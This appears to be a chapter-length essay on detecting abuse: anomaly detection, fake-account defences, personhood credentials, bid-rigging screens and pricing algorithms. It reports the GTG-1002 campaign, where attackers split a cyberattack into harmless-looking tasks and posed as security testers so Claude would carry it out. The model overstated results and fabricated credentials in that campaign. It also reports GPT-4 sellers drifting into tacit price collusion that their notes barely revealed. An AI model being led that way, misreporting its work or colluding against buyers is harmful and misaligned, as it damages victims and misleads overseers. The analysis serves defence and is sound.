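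The attackers used Anthropic's model Claude for an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. Their software divided the operation into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate by itself. They also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing clients' defences. Claude could read every message, but this was not enough to reveal the purpose, because the attackers had lied about it.

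According to Anthropic, sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Its investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as they found them. A pattern over many actions therefore exposed the group, but the pattern emerged only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. This is the company's own account of a campaign it caught. It includes no false-positive rate and no evidence about campaigns that escaped notice.

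Combining steps can help distinguish attackers from honest users, but the result can mislead. Suppose each of ten kinds of technical task is requested by 20% of honest accounts in a given month. If the requests were independent, only about one honest account in ten million would make all ten. But they are not independent, since a firm that tests its clients' security may request all ten every month, and its record could closely resemble an attacker's. The best way to tell them apart is to ask the supposed client whether it ordered the test.

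If ten accounts each request one of the tasks, none of them looks unusual. The monitor can combine their steps only after it has linked the accounts, but this may be worth the effort in this field. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that orchestration, not technical skill, now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones, though its sample included only actors it had caught.

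### Unusual is not the same as malicious

Even when abuse stands out, many innocent things do too. Forrest and colleagues tested a forwarding loop, in which two users' settings send mail back and forth between them. The loop isn't an attack, although it can slow the machines down. Its mismatch rate was 2.3% with a window of 11 calls. One of the successful intrusions scored 0.3%, and the weakest run of another scored 1.7%. Any threshold on this rate low enough to catch both intrusions will also flag the loop.

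*Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) asks why anomaly detection was popular in research but rare in practice. They argue that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding meaningful exceptions. They also describe a "semantic gap" between a report that something is unusual and an explanation that a security team can act on. A large download may be a theft or a backup, and the statistics that make it stand out don't distinguish the two.

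Later results depend heavily on how the detector was tested. *Learning Patterns from Unix Process Execution Traces for Intrusion Detection* (1997) reported that machine learning could separate every abnormal run of sendmail from the normal ones in its test traces. But traces from one program can't establish how many alarms a security team would face over months of ordinary use, when attacks are rare. Researchers who later studied system-call monitoring often criticised its false alarms. An analyst shown the output of a later anomaly detector found it of little use because it gave no hint of why the activity had looked suspicious. An attacker who knows the detector's profile of normal behaviour can also imitate it.

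Designers can partly compensate by making false alarms less harmful. Somayaji (2002), in *Operating System Stability and Security through Process Homeostasis*, built a monitor into the Linux operating system that slows a program down when it behaves unusually. A short delay harms a legitimate program less than a shutdown would, so a higher false-positive rate is tolerable. The same reasoning would favour a delayed payment over a ban when a grant fund has only statistical grounds for suspicion.

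### Defences that need no theory of intent

Defenders can reasonably reply that they rarely need to know anyone's intentions. Narrow permissions would have protected Tymshare's billing records and would limit the damage from a stolen token or a misled AI assistant. Separation of duties, which requires different people to complete different parts of a sensitive task, stops an employee from both adding a supplier to a company's books and approving payments to it. Correlating activity across accounts can expose an operation whose individual steps look harmless.

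These measures address much of the problem, and the first two can work without extra surveillance, but they have drawbacks. Narrow permissions slow people down when their work changes, and some jobs need dangerous powers. The hospital can restrict its clerk to patients with appointments, but an emergency doctor may need any patient's record at short notice. Separation of duties fails if the two employees secretly cooperate or if one person controls both accounts. Correlation takes some privacy from honest users, as any linking of accounts does.

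### Who writes the log

All of this assumes that the log is accurate, so the monitored party must not be able to write, alter or delete entries about itself. Its actions should trigger entries, but something outside its control should determine their contents.

One attack on sendmail replaced part of the running program with the attacker's code, so the attacker could have controlled anything sendmail wrote in its own log from then on. Forrest and colleagues instead recorded the system calls with a separate tracing program, and Somayaji put his monitor in the core of the operating system. An intruder who gains full control of the machine may still be able to tamper with the log, so it is a good idea to send a copy to another machine.

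An AI agent's account of its own work can be wrong without any attempt to deceive the monitor. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work. The attackers had to check its results. A company that relies on an agent's summary likewise needs to check it against evidence from the systems the agent used.

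Denying the watched party direct access to the log is also not enough. The file that Tymshare lost was a record it used to bill its customers. The customer did not need permission to write to the file, because the compiler had permission and wrote to it for her.

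## Detecting one person behind many accounts

Separation of duties and quadratic funding both fail when one person secretly controls several accounts. A monitor can try to infer who is behind each account from the account's connections or behaviour. Or it can ask users to prove that they hold only one account.

### Why strangers cannot prove they are different people

In 2002 Douceur asked how a computer could tell whether two others, which it knows only through their messages, belong to different parties. The computer has three possible sources of information: a trusted agency that certifies identities, its own tests, and vouching by identities it has already accepted. Douceur argued that in any large system, the last two are not enough without the agency.

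A computer that tests identities itself must set a task that two parties could complete but one could not. For example, it can send each identity a number y and ask for numbers x and z such that applying a standard scrambling function to x, y and z together gives a result ending in n zero bits. These numbers can be found only by trial and error, which takes time proportional to 2ⁿ⁻¹, but checking an answer takes a single calculation. If the deadline gives the weakest honest computer just enough time to solve one puzzle, an attacker with an equally weak computer can answer for only one identity.

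Attackers usually have better computers than the weakest participant, and an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass as ρ parties. A fund that accepts donors with old phones must set a computational puzzle that an old phone can solve, so someone with a computer 1,000 times as fast can get 1,000 accounts. Making the puzzle harder would exclude the old phones before it excluded the attacker.

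The tester must also challenge every identity at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can use one computer to solve the puzzle for any number of identities, one after another. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the tester can fill each identity's disk with random data and keep asking for pieces of it, but this leaves little room on the disks for anything else.

Vouching has similar weaknesses. Suppose a system accepts any newcomer vouched for by q accepted identities. An attacker who gets q identities through the first test can make them vouch for as many others as she likes. If honest computers test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with minimal resources can get more than one identity accepted. For example, with 10,000 honest computers and q set to 100, she can show a different identity to each group of 100 and gain 100 accepted identities.

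Douceur concludes that a system without an authority would need participants with nearly equal resources, simultaneous tests across the whole system, and more participants vouching for each newcomer than there are faulty participants. He considers these conditions unrealistic at large scale. The authority need not be official, though. One storage system based identities on internet addresses, so it relied, perhaps without its designers noticing, on the organisation that allocates them. Douceur pointed out that a proposed privacy feature for those addresses would weaken this safeguard.

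An appointed authority still has to make sure that each party gets only one certificate, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for doing this. In practice somebody has to check manually or in person, and the authority must also discover and cancel lost or stolen identities.

### Friendships as evidence

Friendships between users can make fake accounts harder to exploit, even without a central authority. An attacker can easily open a million accounts and link them to one another, but each link to an honest user needs that user's consent. If honest users rarely consent, only a few links, called attack edges, will connect the fake accounts to honest ones.

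*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) turned this idea into a test that users can run themselves. Each user sets a random but fixed rule for passing on messages, so that any message from one particular friend always goes to another particular friend. A message that follows these rules for a set number of steps traces a route. Two routes that cross the same link in the same direction follow the same path from then on.

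A user accepts a newcomer if their routes meet. With n honest users, routes of about √n log n steps are very likely to meet, for the same reason that two people in a small crowd often share a birthday. A fake's route can reach the honest users only over an attack edge. Fakes' routes that cross the same attack edge merge and differ only in how many steps they have left, so there are at most about √n log n distinct routes. Each can register only one identity, so one attack edge admits at most about that many fakes.

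Yu, Gibbons and colleagues report in *SybilLimit* that, in a simulated network of a million users, the earlier method accepts nearly 2,000 fakes per attack edge, and any number of fakes beyond about 15,000 attack edges. SybilLimit uses many routes from each user and checks whether their last steps coincide, which reduces the number to about 10 per attack edge and maintains that limit up to about 100,000 attack edges. The number of fakes accepted per attack edge grows only with the logarithm of the number of users. They also prove that no method of this type can reduce it below a constant, so an attacker who befriends enough honest users will always get some fakes accepted.

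A company that runs a social network can use a simpler method because it has the whole list of friendships. SybilRank, which Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues introduced in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (2012), starts with some accounts that staff have checked by hand. It divides a fixed amount of "trust" equally among them. At every step, each account splits all its trust equally among its friends and receives a share of theirs:

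new trust of v = sum, over v's friends u, of (trust of u ÷ number of u's friends)

SybilRank stops the process after roughly log n steps. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result, with the most suspicious at the bottom.

In an example from Cao and colleagues, accounts 1 to 5 are honest and 6 to 9 are fake:

```
Links between honest users:  1–2  1–5  2–3  2–4  3–4  3–5
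Attack edge:                 5–6
Links between fakes:         6–7  6–9  7–8  7–9  8–9
```

Accounts 1 and 2 each start with 324 units of trust. In the first step, account 1 gives 162 units to each of its two friends, and account 2 gives 108 to each of its three. The table shows how the trust is distributed after four steps.

| Account | Friends | Trust | Trust per friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 93 | 46.5 |
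| 2 | 3 | 131 | 43.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 144 | 48.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 92 | 46.0 |
| 5 | 3 | 90 | 30.0 |
| 6 (fake) | 3 | 54 | 18.0 |
| 7 (fake) | 3 | 16 | 5.3 |
| 8 (fake) | 2 | 12 | 6.0 |
| 9 (fake) | 3 | 16 | 5.3 |

Every honest account scores higher than every fake, because little trust has crossed the single attack edge in so few steps. User 5 has the lowest score of the honest accounts because she gives a third of her trust to a fake at every step. With many more steps, all nine accounts would approach 27 units per friend and the ranking would be useless.

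Cao and colleagues prove that if an attacker places g attack edges at random, the number of fake accounts that outrank honest users grows no faster than g log n. The proof assumes that the honest part of the network is "fast mixing", meaning that the position of a random walk through it soon hardly depends on where the walk started.

### SybilRank at Tuenti

Cao and colleagues tried the method on Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, using data on its 11 million accounts from August 2011. Tuenti had 14 full-time employees who reviewed accounts that users had reported, and only about 5% of the reported accounts were fake.

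Cao and colleagues inspected the 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts and found that all were fake. They then checked 100 random accounts from each successive group of 50,000. All 100 were fake in the lowest group, and the share across the lowest 200,000 accounts was around 90%. Above that, the share fell abruptly to about 50% and then 10%, which they attribute to fakes that had befriended many real users.

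Reviewing those 200,000 accounts would take staff about 570 hours and expose about 180,000 fakes. Cao and colleagues estimate that finding as many through user reports would take 10,300 hours. This large practical gain comes from a record that contains no messages and no evidence of motive. About 20,000 of the suspects would still be honest people, so Tuenti needed the human review. Outsiders do not know the method's recall, because Tuenti did not allow the researchers to publish their estimate of how many fakes the network contained.

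The researchers also prepared the data in ways that probably helped. They removed links from accounts with extremely many friends, since some well-maintained fakes had that many, and postponed judging new users, who have few friends whether honest or not.

### When honest users look like fakes

Sybil defences based on social networks can mistake an isolated group of honest people for an attack. *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) compared four of these methods, including SybilGuard and SybilLimit. All four in effect ranked accounts by how well connected they were to a chosen trusted user, so they favoured that user's own community over everyone else.

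One experiment used networks of 512 honest users, with friendships rearranged until only five links joined one half to the other. Forty links connected 256 fake accounts to randomly chosen honest users. The four methods then ranked accounts little better than chance. This is understandable, since about 20 of the 40 links would have led to the trusted user's half, which had only five links to the other honest half. Across eight real networks, accuracy also tended to be lower where the division into communities was sharper, with a correlation of −0.81.

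SybilRank partly solves this by starting with trusted users in every large community, as Cao and colleagues did at Tuenti. This requires identifying the communities first. A small group of recent immigrants who mostly know one another could still get low scores despite having done nothing wrong.

### When fakes have honest friends

The opposite error occurs when fake accounts link to honest users rather than to each other. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) examined about 660,000 fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network with 220 million users. More than 70% of them had no link to any other fake account. The largest connected group contained 63,541 accounts, but it had 73 links to honest users for every link between its own members.

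Even those links between fakes seem to have been accidental. Attackers' software sent friend requests to popular users, who included successful fakes, and fakes accept almost every request they receive. Detection may have been easier on Tuenti because people could join only by invitation, so each fake started with a link to whoever had invited it.

A small change to the worked graph shows why this defeats SybilRank. If we remove accounts 6 to 9 and add a single fake, F, that has befriended users 1 and 4, then after four steps F has 37 units of trust per friend, the same as honest user 5. Swapping F with 5 and 3 with 4 leaves the list of friendships and the two trusted users unchanged, so no method that uses only this information can distinguish F from user 5, however many steps it takes.

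Yang and colleagues had more success using evidence of how honest users respond to friend requests. On average, people accepted 79% of requests from honest users but only 26% of those from fakes. Friends of a fake also seldom knew each other. Their simple rule flagged accounts that sent many requests, had a low acceptance rate and had few friendships among their friends. In a test on 1,000 fakes and 1,000 honest accounts, it caught 98.7% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the honest accounts.

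Half a percent of 220 million accounts is 1.1 million, so Renren adjusted the thresholds before using the rule. It then banned nearly 100,000 accounts in about six months. Complaints amounted to about 1.5% of bans, and nearly half of the complaints Renren examined came from owners of fake accounts. Yang and colleagues treat the complaint rate as an upper bound on false positives, but it can't be one if some wrongly banned people did not complain.

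An attacker who knows the rule can make her fakes accept each other's requests. Let α be the share of honest users who accept a fake's request, β the acceptance rate an account needs to avoid suspicion, and p the share of its requests that go to other fakes. To stay undetected it needs

p + α(1 − p) ≥ β

With α = 0.26 and β = 0.5, p must be at least 0.32. Out of 100 requests, about 32 then create links to fakes and 18 create links to honest users. The links between fakes form the kind of close-knit group that graph methods are good at finding, so combining the two kinds of evidence leaves the attacker with fewer options. The combination fails if a fake is convincing enough to get half its requests accepted by honest users, because p can then be zero.

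*Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, which Facebook's researchers developed to judge new accounts after only a few friend requests, based on who receives the requests and how they respond. It ranked a random fake as more suspicious than a random real user over 90% of the time. Íntegro instead predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes and gives their links less weight. Boshmaf (2016) reports that at Tuenti its precision, the share of flags that are right, was up to ten times SybilRank's. However, Íntegro requires the monitor to profile honest users for gullibility.

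### Accounts that act together

Fakes without friendships among themselves may still reveal a common owner by doing the same things at the same time. Yang and colleagues compared the links to blogs and videos that Renren's fakes had shared. If two accounts shared the sets A and B, their similarity is

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of items both shared divided by the number that at least one shared. Two accounts that each shared four items, three of them the same, have a similarity of 3/5, or 0.6. The same formula applied to what they shared on a given day measures how closely their timing matches.

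Of about 237,000 fakes that had shared anything, more than half had at least one partner that had shared exactly the same items. Pairs with a content similarity of about 0.95 had a time similarity of almost 0.92 when measured by day. Many of the people who shared a popular ordinary blog were friends, because readers passed it on to their friends. The spam blogs had far fewer friendships among their sharers, because each fake promoted the blog separately.

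Yang and colleagues say that two fake accounts that shared exactly the same items are obviously under one attacker's control. That seems too strong, because a quarter of these fakes shared only one item before Renren banned them, and two strangers can share the same popular link. Yang and colleagues also compared only accounts already known to be fake, so their results don't show how often honest users would be wrongly flagged. Fans of a band may all post its new video within an hour, and campaigners often agree to post on the same day.

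A monitor could require many matches over several weeks before it raises an alarm. This would avoid flagging most of the fans, but it would miss owners who discard accounts quickly. It would also miss owners whose accounts rarely repeat each other, and AI models have made it much easier to vary what each account posts.

### When every persona writes differently

Before language models, one person could not write original posts for 1,000 accounts, so attackers reused the same material across them, sometimes with slight changes. A language model can give every account its own biography, opinions and style, and write its replies to strangers. This also makes it less useful to connect accounts through their owners' writing, as in the matching of Hacker News users to LinkedIn profiles described earlier. Such techniques depend on details that a real person reveals in both places, and invented personas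 need not share any.

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), by Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, describes fox8, a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write posts and promote suspicious websites. Yang and Menczer found the network because some accounts had posted the chatbot's stock refusals, which began with phrases such as "as an AI language model". A filter that deleted those posts would have removed the clue, so we can conclude little about such accounts in general from the ones that investigators find. Software designed to recognise AI-written text did not reliably distinguish the fox8 accounts from human ones.

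In January 2026, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, an article in *Science*, warned of a more capable successor: groups of AI-controlled personas that keep persistent identities, remember earlier conversations, coordinate with each other and adjust to people's reactions. The article does not measure how many such swarms are operating. Its argument that they are harder to detect is plausible, because a swarm can vary the wording and timing that older monitors compare.

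The personas still have to serve their owner's purpose, so if she wants to promote one website or collect matching funds for one project, they must eventually favour it. A monitor can look for that shared target, but real supporters favour it too. As with the perfectly imitated crowd of donors, better analysis of the same record will not distinguish the personas from the real supporters.

### Proving uniqueness instead of inferring it

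A site can avoid this guesswork by requiring evidence that each account belongs to a different person. Asking everyone for a passport would provide that evidence but end anonymity on the site. *Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, proposes a more private system in which an issuer gives each person at most one credential. The person can use it on many sites without letting the sites or the issuer connect her activities.

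One way to build this works as follows.

1. A woman visits an issuer, such as a government office, which checks that she is a real person and has not enrolled before.
2. Her phone creates a secret number. The issuer signs it electronically without seeing it.
3. When she joins a site, the phone combines the secret with the site's name to produce a pseudonym. It also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the pseudonym comes from a signed secret without revealing the secret.
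4. If she tries to open a second account there, the phone produces the same pseudonym and the site refuses. On another site her pseudonym is different.

The issuer knows who has enrolled but not where they use their credentials. The site knows that an account holder has enrolled and whether she already has another account there, but not her name. Even if the issuer and the site compare records, the cryptography gives them no way to match an account to a name. They might still identify the account holder from her internet address, or because few people have enrolled. If a site accepts several issuers, someone who enrols with each of them can open several accounts.

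For a single vote or donation, a one-use token may be enough. The issuer can sign it with a blind signature, a technique David Chaum invented in the 1980s. In a toy version that uses remainders after division by 33, anyone can check a signature by cubing it, but only the issuer knows the secret exponent, 7, needed to make one.

1. The woman's phone chooses a token, 5, and a random disguise, 2. It calculates 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends the issuer the remainder, 7.
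2. The issuer checks that she has not yet had a token for this round. It calculates 7⁷ and returns the remainder, 28.
3. The phone divides 28 by the disguise and gets 14, which is the issuer's signature on 5.
4. She gives the site 5 and 14. The site cubes 14, gets the remainder 5, and accepts the token. It records that 5 has been spent.

The issuer has seen 7 and 28, and the site has seen 5 and 14. Any other valid token could have produced the same 7 with a different disguise, so the issuer can't work out which token was hers. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, which makes the secret exponent impractical to discover. They also scramble the token first to prevent forgery.

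Tokens reveal less than pseudonyms because a site cannot tell whether tokens from different rounds came from the same person. This also means the site cannot ban someone for past abuse. A pseudonym allows a lasting ban, but a mistaken ban is then more serious because the person cannot return under another name.

### What happened on Idena

A credential shows that a person enrolled, but not that she controls the account now. Idena, a blockchain that tries to give each person one account and an equal say, has been a test of how much this matters. Participants all over the world solve picture puzzles during the same short session rather than show a passport. The theory is that nobody can solve the puzzles for many accounts at once. This is essentially Douceur's simultaneous test with human attention as the scarce resource.

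*Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) found that by May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of Idena's accounts. Real people were behind those accounts, but they had rented them out or surrendered them to someone else. Idena's test had counted people reasonably well but failed to establish who controlled the accounts.

A quadratic fund creates a strong incentive to rent verified accounts. An owner with 100 dollars to split among them would profit at any price below 100 dollars per account, and many people would accept much less.

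Privacy can make renting harder to notice. Idena's transactions are public, so an observer can see payments from many accounts to one. Unlinkable credentials hide such connections by design. The fund could still notice that 50 verified donors all used the same computer, but it would then be monitoring links again, with the same risk to a family or a library whose members share a computer.

### Systems in use

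The parts of this design already in use often certify something other than a unique person. Apple's Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, use blind signatures to assure websites that a visitor has a genuine Apple device and account. This spares honest visitors from solving puzzles, but someone with 25 phones can still look like 25 visitors. Gitcoin's uniqueness score only estimates whether a donor is a unique person.

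European Union law requires member states to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. A wallet can let someone prove her age without giving her name, but a site that limits each person to one account also needs a pseudonym that stays the same on every visit.

World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, comes closest to a global personhood credential. It photographs people's irises and refuses anyone whose irises match an earlier enrolment. This is a strong check for duplicates, but it requires people to submit to a biometric scan. It also cannot ensure that the person who enrolled is the one who later uses the credential. Checking the user's face every time would make it harder to hand the account over, but someone renting out their account could pass the check themselves and then do whatever the renter had paid for.

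## Detecting collusion in prices, bids and votes

Identity checks can't catch the 25 friends the project owner bribed, so the fund has to find evidence of an agreement. Competition authorities have looked for secret agreements between firms for more than a century, usually starting with little more than prices and bids.

### Why matching prices do not prove an agreement

Suppose two petrol stations face each other on a remote road. Each earns 20 cents a litre and sells 1,000 litres a day, for a daily profit of 200 dollars. If one cuts its price by 5 cents, it might sell 1,600 litres and make 240 dollars that day. But the other owner sees the new price and matches it by the next morning. Each station then sells 1,000 litres at a margin of 15 cents and makes 150 dollars a day, so the station that cut its price first gains 40 dollars once and loses 50 dollars every day afterwards.

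Both owners can work this out, so both leave their prices unchanged without speaking. Their signs would show the same prices if they had secretly agreed on them.

Lawyers call the silent version conscious parallelism, which is legal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, applies only to a "contract, combination . . . or conspiracy", so it requires an agreement. This is partly because a court can't sensibly order the two owners to ignore the sign across the road, though it can order them not to discuss prices.

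In *Bell Atlantic Corporation v. William Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court considered what plaintiffs must allege beyond parallel conduct. The defendants were regional telephone companies that had inherited local monopolies from the break-up of AT&T. Customers alleged that the companies had all obstructed new competitors and stayed out of each other's territories. The customers also quoted a chief executive as saying that competing in a neighbour's territory might make a quick dollar but would not be right.

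The Court dismissed the case. Each company had its own reasons to resist newcomers and avoid competing with its neighbours, so the conduct was as consistent with independent decisions as with a conspiracy. A complaint has to include facts that suggest an agreement.

The Court worried about discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Discovery could have covered seven years of records from some of America's largest companies, and defendants sometimes settle weak claims to avoid the expense. The decision therefore determines how suspicious a firm's public conduct must look before a plaintiff may examine its private records. Justice Stevens, dissenting, agreed that parallel conduct alone is not illegal but thought the companies should at least have had to respond to the allegation. His objection is serious because the evidence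 plaintiffs need to qualify for discovery is often available only through discovery.

Plaintiffs can fill the gap with "plus factors". *Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law* defines these as actions and outcomes, beyond parallel conduct, that fit explicit coordination well and independent conduct badly. One example, from Page's *Communication and Concerted Action*, is conduct that would be against a firm's interest unless its rivals had agreed to do the same. If one petrol station raised its price by 30 cents while its costs were falling, and kept it there for a week before the other followed, we would want to know why its owner expected the other station to follow.

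Courts can still weigh such evidence badly. According to *Antitrust's Interdependence Paradox* (2025), they discount circumstantial evidence of price fixing in the markets where price fixing is easiest. Parallel prices are weaker evidence of collusion when there are only a few sellers, because those sellers can keep prices high without an agreement. But a cartel is also more likely to exist in such a market.

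Suppose 30% of markets with three sellers have a cartel, and prices move together in 90% of those with a cartel and 60% of those without. Parallel prices then raise the probability of a cartel to 39%. In markets with 20 sellers, suppose only 2% have a cartel, and prices move together in 90% of those with one and 5% of those without. Parallel prices are much stronger evidence here, but they raise the probability of a cartel to only 27%. A court that looked only at the strength of the evidence would be more suspicious of the market with 20 sellers, even though a cartel is less likely there.

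### Screening bids for signs of a cartel

Competition authorities can search for cartels before anyone complains, although many of their cases start when a member confesses in return for leniency. To search, they can use screens, which are statistics that tend to differ between collusion and competition. Screens work particularly well on construction tenders, where firms submit sealed bids and the lowest usually wins.

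A bid-rigging cartel chooses the winner in advance, and its other members submit cover bids, which are deliberately too high. Cover bids tend to cluster because firms base them on the chosen winner's price, not on their own costs. The gap below them tends to be wide because, as the consultancy Swiss Economics explains in *Detecting Bid Rigging*, the bidders build in a safety margin. Two screens measure these effects:

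coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the bids ÷ their mean

gap ratio = (second-lowest bid − lowest bid) ÷ average gap between neighbouring bids

The table applies them to three invented tenders for the same road, with bids in thousands of Swiss francs.

| | Competing firms | Ordinary cartel | Cartel that knows the screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bids | 920, 945, 1,000, 1,040, 1,095 | 1,000, 1,040, 1,046, 1,051, 1,058 | 1,000, 1,025, 1,080, 1,120, 1,190 |
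| Coefficient of variation | 7.1% | 2.2% | 7.0% |
| Gap between the two lowest | 25 | 40 | 25 |
| Average gap | 43.75 | 14.5 | 47.5 |
| Gap ratio | 0.57 | 2.8 | 0.53 |

The ordinary cartel stands out on both screens, but the careful one looks almost exactly like the competing firms, even though the buyer still pays 80,000 francs too much. The careful cartel can easily imitate competition because its cover bids aren't meant to win, so their exact values hardly matter.

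Huber and Imhof (2019), in *Machine learning with screens for detecting bid-rigging cartels*, tested such screens on 584 Swiss tenders for road construction and related work. Four cartels had rigged 299 of them, and the other 285 dated from after the relevant cartel had collapsed or come under investigation. One model, a form of regression that keeps only the most useful predictors, flagged 86% of the rigged tenders and wrongly flagged 18% of the others. Another, which averaged several machine-learning methods, flagged 83% and 15%. The gap ratio and the coefficient of variation were the most useful screens, but removing both made little difference because other screens captured much of the same information.

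About half of these tenders were rigged, so 83% of the first model's flags were right. If 5% of tenders were rigged, the same error rates would make only 20% of its flags right. Requiring a higher predicted probability of collusion reduced false alarms, but missed cases increased much faster than false alarms fell. Huber and Imhof recommend using flags only to decide where to look next, for example to check whether the same group of firms keeps taking turns to win. An authority can do this from the official bid records without alerting the cartel.

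The test was also easier than finding an unknown cartel, because Huber and Imhof split the tenders at random, so the model had usually seen other tenders from the same cartel. Accuracy can drop when a model is tested on other cartels. In *Public procurement cartels* (2026), Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues report 97% accuracy when they trained and tested a model on a single cartel, but 70% to 84% across different types of cartel and countries. *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* (2025) reports somewhat better results for models tested on markets they had not trained on, with average accuracy of 91% across eight markets in Switzerland and Okinawa, and 84% across twelve markets.

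All these models learned from detected cartels. Research cited in *Rigged bids, real costs*, by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, suggests that authorities detect fewer than a fifth of cartels. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on competition policy, notes that authorities rarely publish the success rates of their screens, so we know little about how well screens work outside research.

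Colluding firms find it harder to evade tests that compare bids with costs. A firm whose depot is 5 kilometres from the site should usually bid less than a similar firm 60 kilometres away, because it spends less on transport. If the losing bids repeatedly fail to reflect such differences, the firms probably did not calculate their bids independently. But the authority needs to know about each firm's depots, spare capacity and current work, and it may mistake a busy firm's high bid for a sign of collusion.

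In ordinary markets, where there are no bids to examine, investigators can look for prices that barely move while costs change a lot, or for a sudden price rise with no obvious cause. The petrol stations could show both patterns without having agreed on anything, so a screen can show that a market is not behaving competitively but can't establish why.

### When software sets the prices

Pricing software can keep prices high even if nobody intends it to. In 2020 Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated markets in which each seller used Q-learning, a method by which a program learns from trial and error. The program estimates the long-run value of charging each possible price after each combination of recent prices. After every period it updates the estimate for the price it has just charged:

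new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × (profit now + d × best estimated value next period)

Here a sets how quickly the program learns and d sets how much weight it gives future profit. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. They still learned to charge more than the competitive price, in effect by the same logic as the petrol stations. If one seller cut its price, the other cut too, and this punishment faded over several periods.

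Sceptics doubted that the programs would sustain such high prices in real markets, because training them was long and costly, often taking hundreds of thousands of simulated periods, and competitors could easily exploit them. *Institutional AI* (2026) adds that how stable these prices are depends on timing and on what the sellers can observe.

Large language models remove the need for that training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024; last revised August 2026) put two sellers in a simulated market for 300 periods. A separate copy of GPT-4 set each seller's prices. Each copy received both sellers' prices for up to 100 past periods, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was also a computer program.

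Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that the model should not undermine profitability. The other pointed out that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92. Even with the instructions that mentioned undercutting, prices averaged 1.69. The instructions that stressed profitability led to still higher prices and profits close to a monopoly's.

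In February 2026, they repeated the test with those instructions and a newer model, GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, and average profit was about 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The much more capable model still produced the effect, though not at full strength. In a separate auction simulation, GPT-4 bid well below an item's value under one set of instructions and about its full value under another.

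To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues reset the GPT-4 runs to an earlier point and replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the next price by 0.039 on average across 3,024 tests, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. These effects are small but show that the notes influenced the prices. But a monitor that searched the notes would have found little, since only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war. Questioning the model would not have helped either, because ChatGPT answered no when the researchers asked whether it would lead a seller into collusion.

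The experiment had only two sellers and a simple market, so it doesn't show how much such software raises prices in shops. But it does show a problem that better monitoring would not solve. The two sellers had no agreement, so an investigator could read every email between them without finding one. Models that can message each other, openly or in hidden form, raise a different problem.

American authorities have so far had more success with software that several competitors share. The Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to landlords using confidential data from competing landlords. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' confidential data to set current rents and train its models only on lease data at least 12 months old. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, a federal appeals court in August 2025 rejected a claim against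 Las Vegas hotels that had licensed Cendyn's pricing software, holding that the licences did not by themselves restrain trade. The guests who sued had dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another.

Some states have gone further. New York has banned landlords from coordinating rents through shared algorithms since December 2025. A California law that took effect in January 2026 prohibits using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing a business into following the algorithm's recommendations. It also makes antitrust cases easier to start under state law, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

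These measures still depend mostly on an agreement, shared data or shared software. Two sellers who separately ask different models to maximise profit may have none of these. In 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior criminal antitrust official at the Justice Department, warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance" (quoted by Fish and colleagues). The warning gives companies good reason to test their software, but it does not make independent high prices illegal.

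### Discounting donors who give together

A grant fund can reduce a payment without proving an agreement between donors. Buterin proposed a rule for this in *Pairwise coordination subsidies*. The ordinary match is a sum over pairs of donors. If two people give c₁ and c₂ to a project, their pair adds 2√(c₁c₂) to its match. Under this formula, 25 donations of 4 dollars form 300 pairs worth 8 dollars each, for a match of 2,400 dollars.

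Buterin's rule, known as pairwise-bounded matching, multiplies each pair's contribution by

M / (M + T)

where M is a number the fund chooses and T measures how much the two people give to the same projects. To calculate T, the fund takes √(c₁c₂) for each project they both support and adds up the results. The more two people's donations overlap, the less their pair attracts. However much they give to a single project, their pair can never attract more than 2M.

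The following table sets M to 4 dollars and assumes that the fund can pay every match in full.

| Who gives | Ordinary match | Match with the discount |
|---|---|---|
| 25 strangers, 4 dollars each to one project | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| A ring of 25 accounts, 4 dollars each to one project | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| The same ring, 100 dollars each to one project | 60,000 | 2,308 |
| A sincere community of 25, 4 dollars each to all of ten projects | 24,000 | 2,182 |
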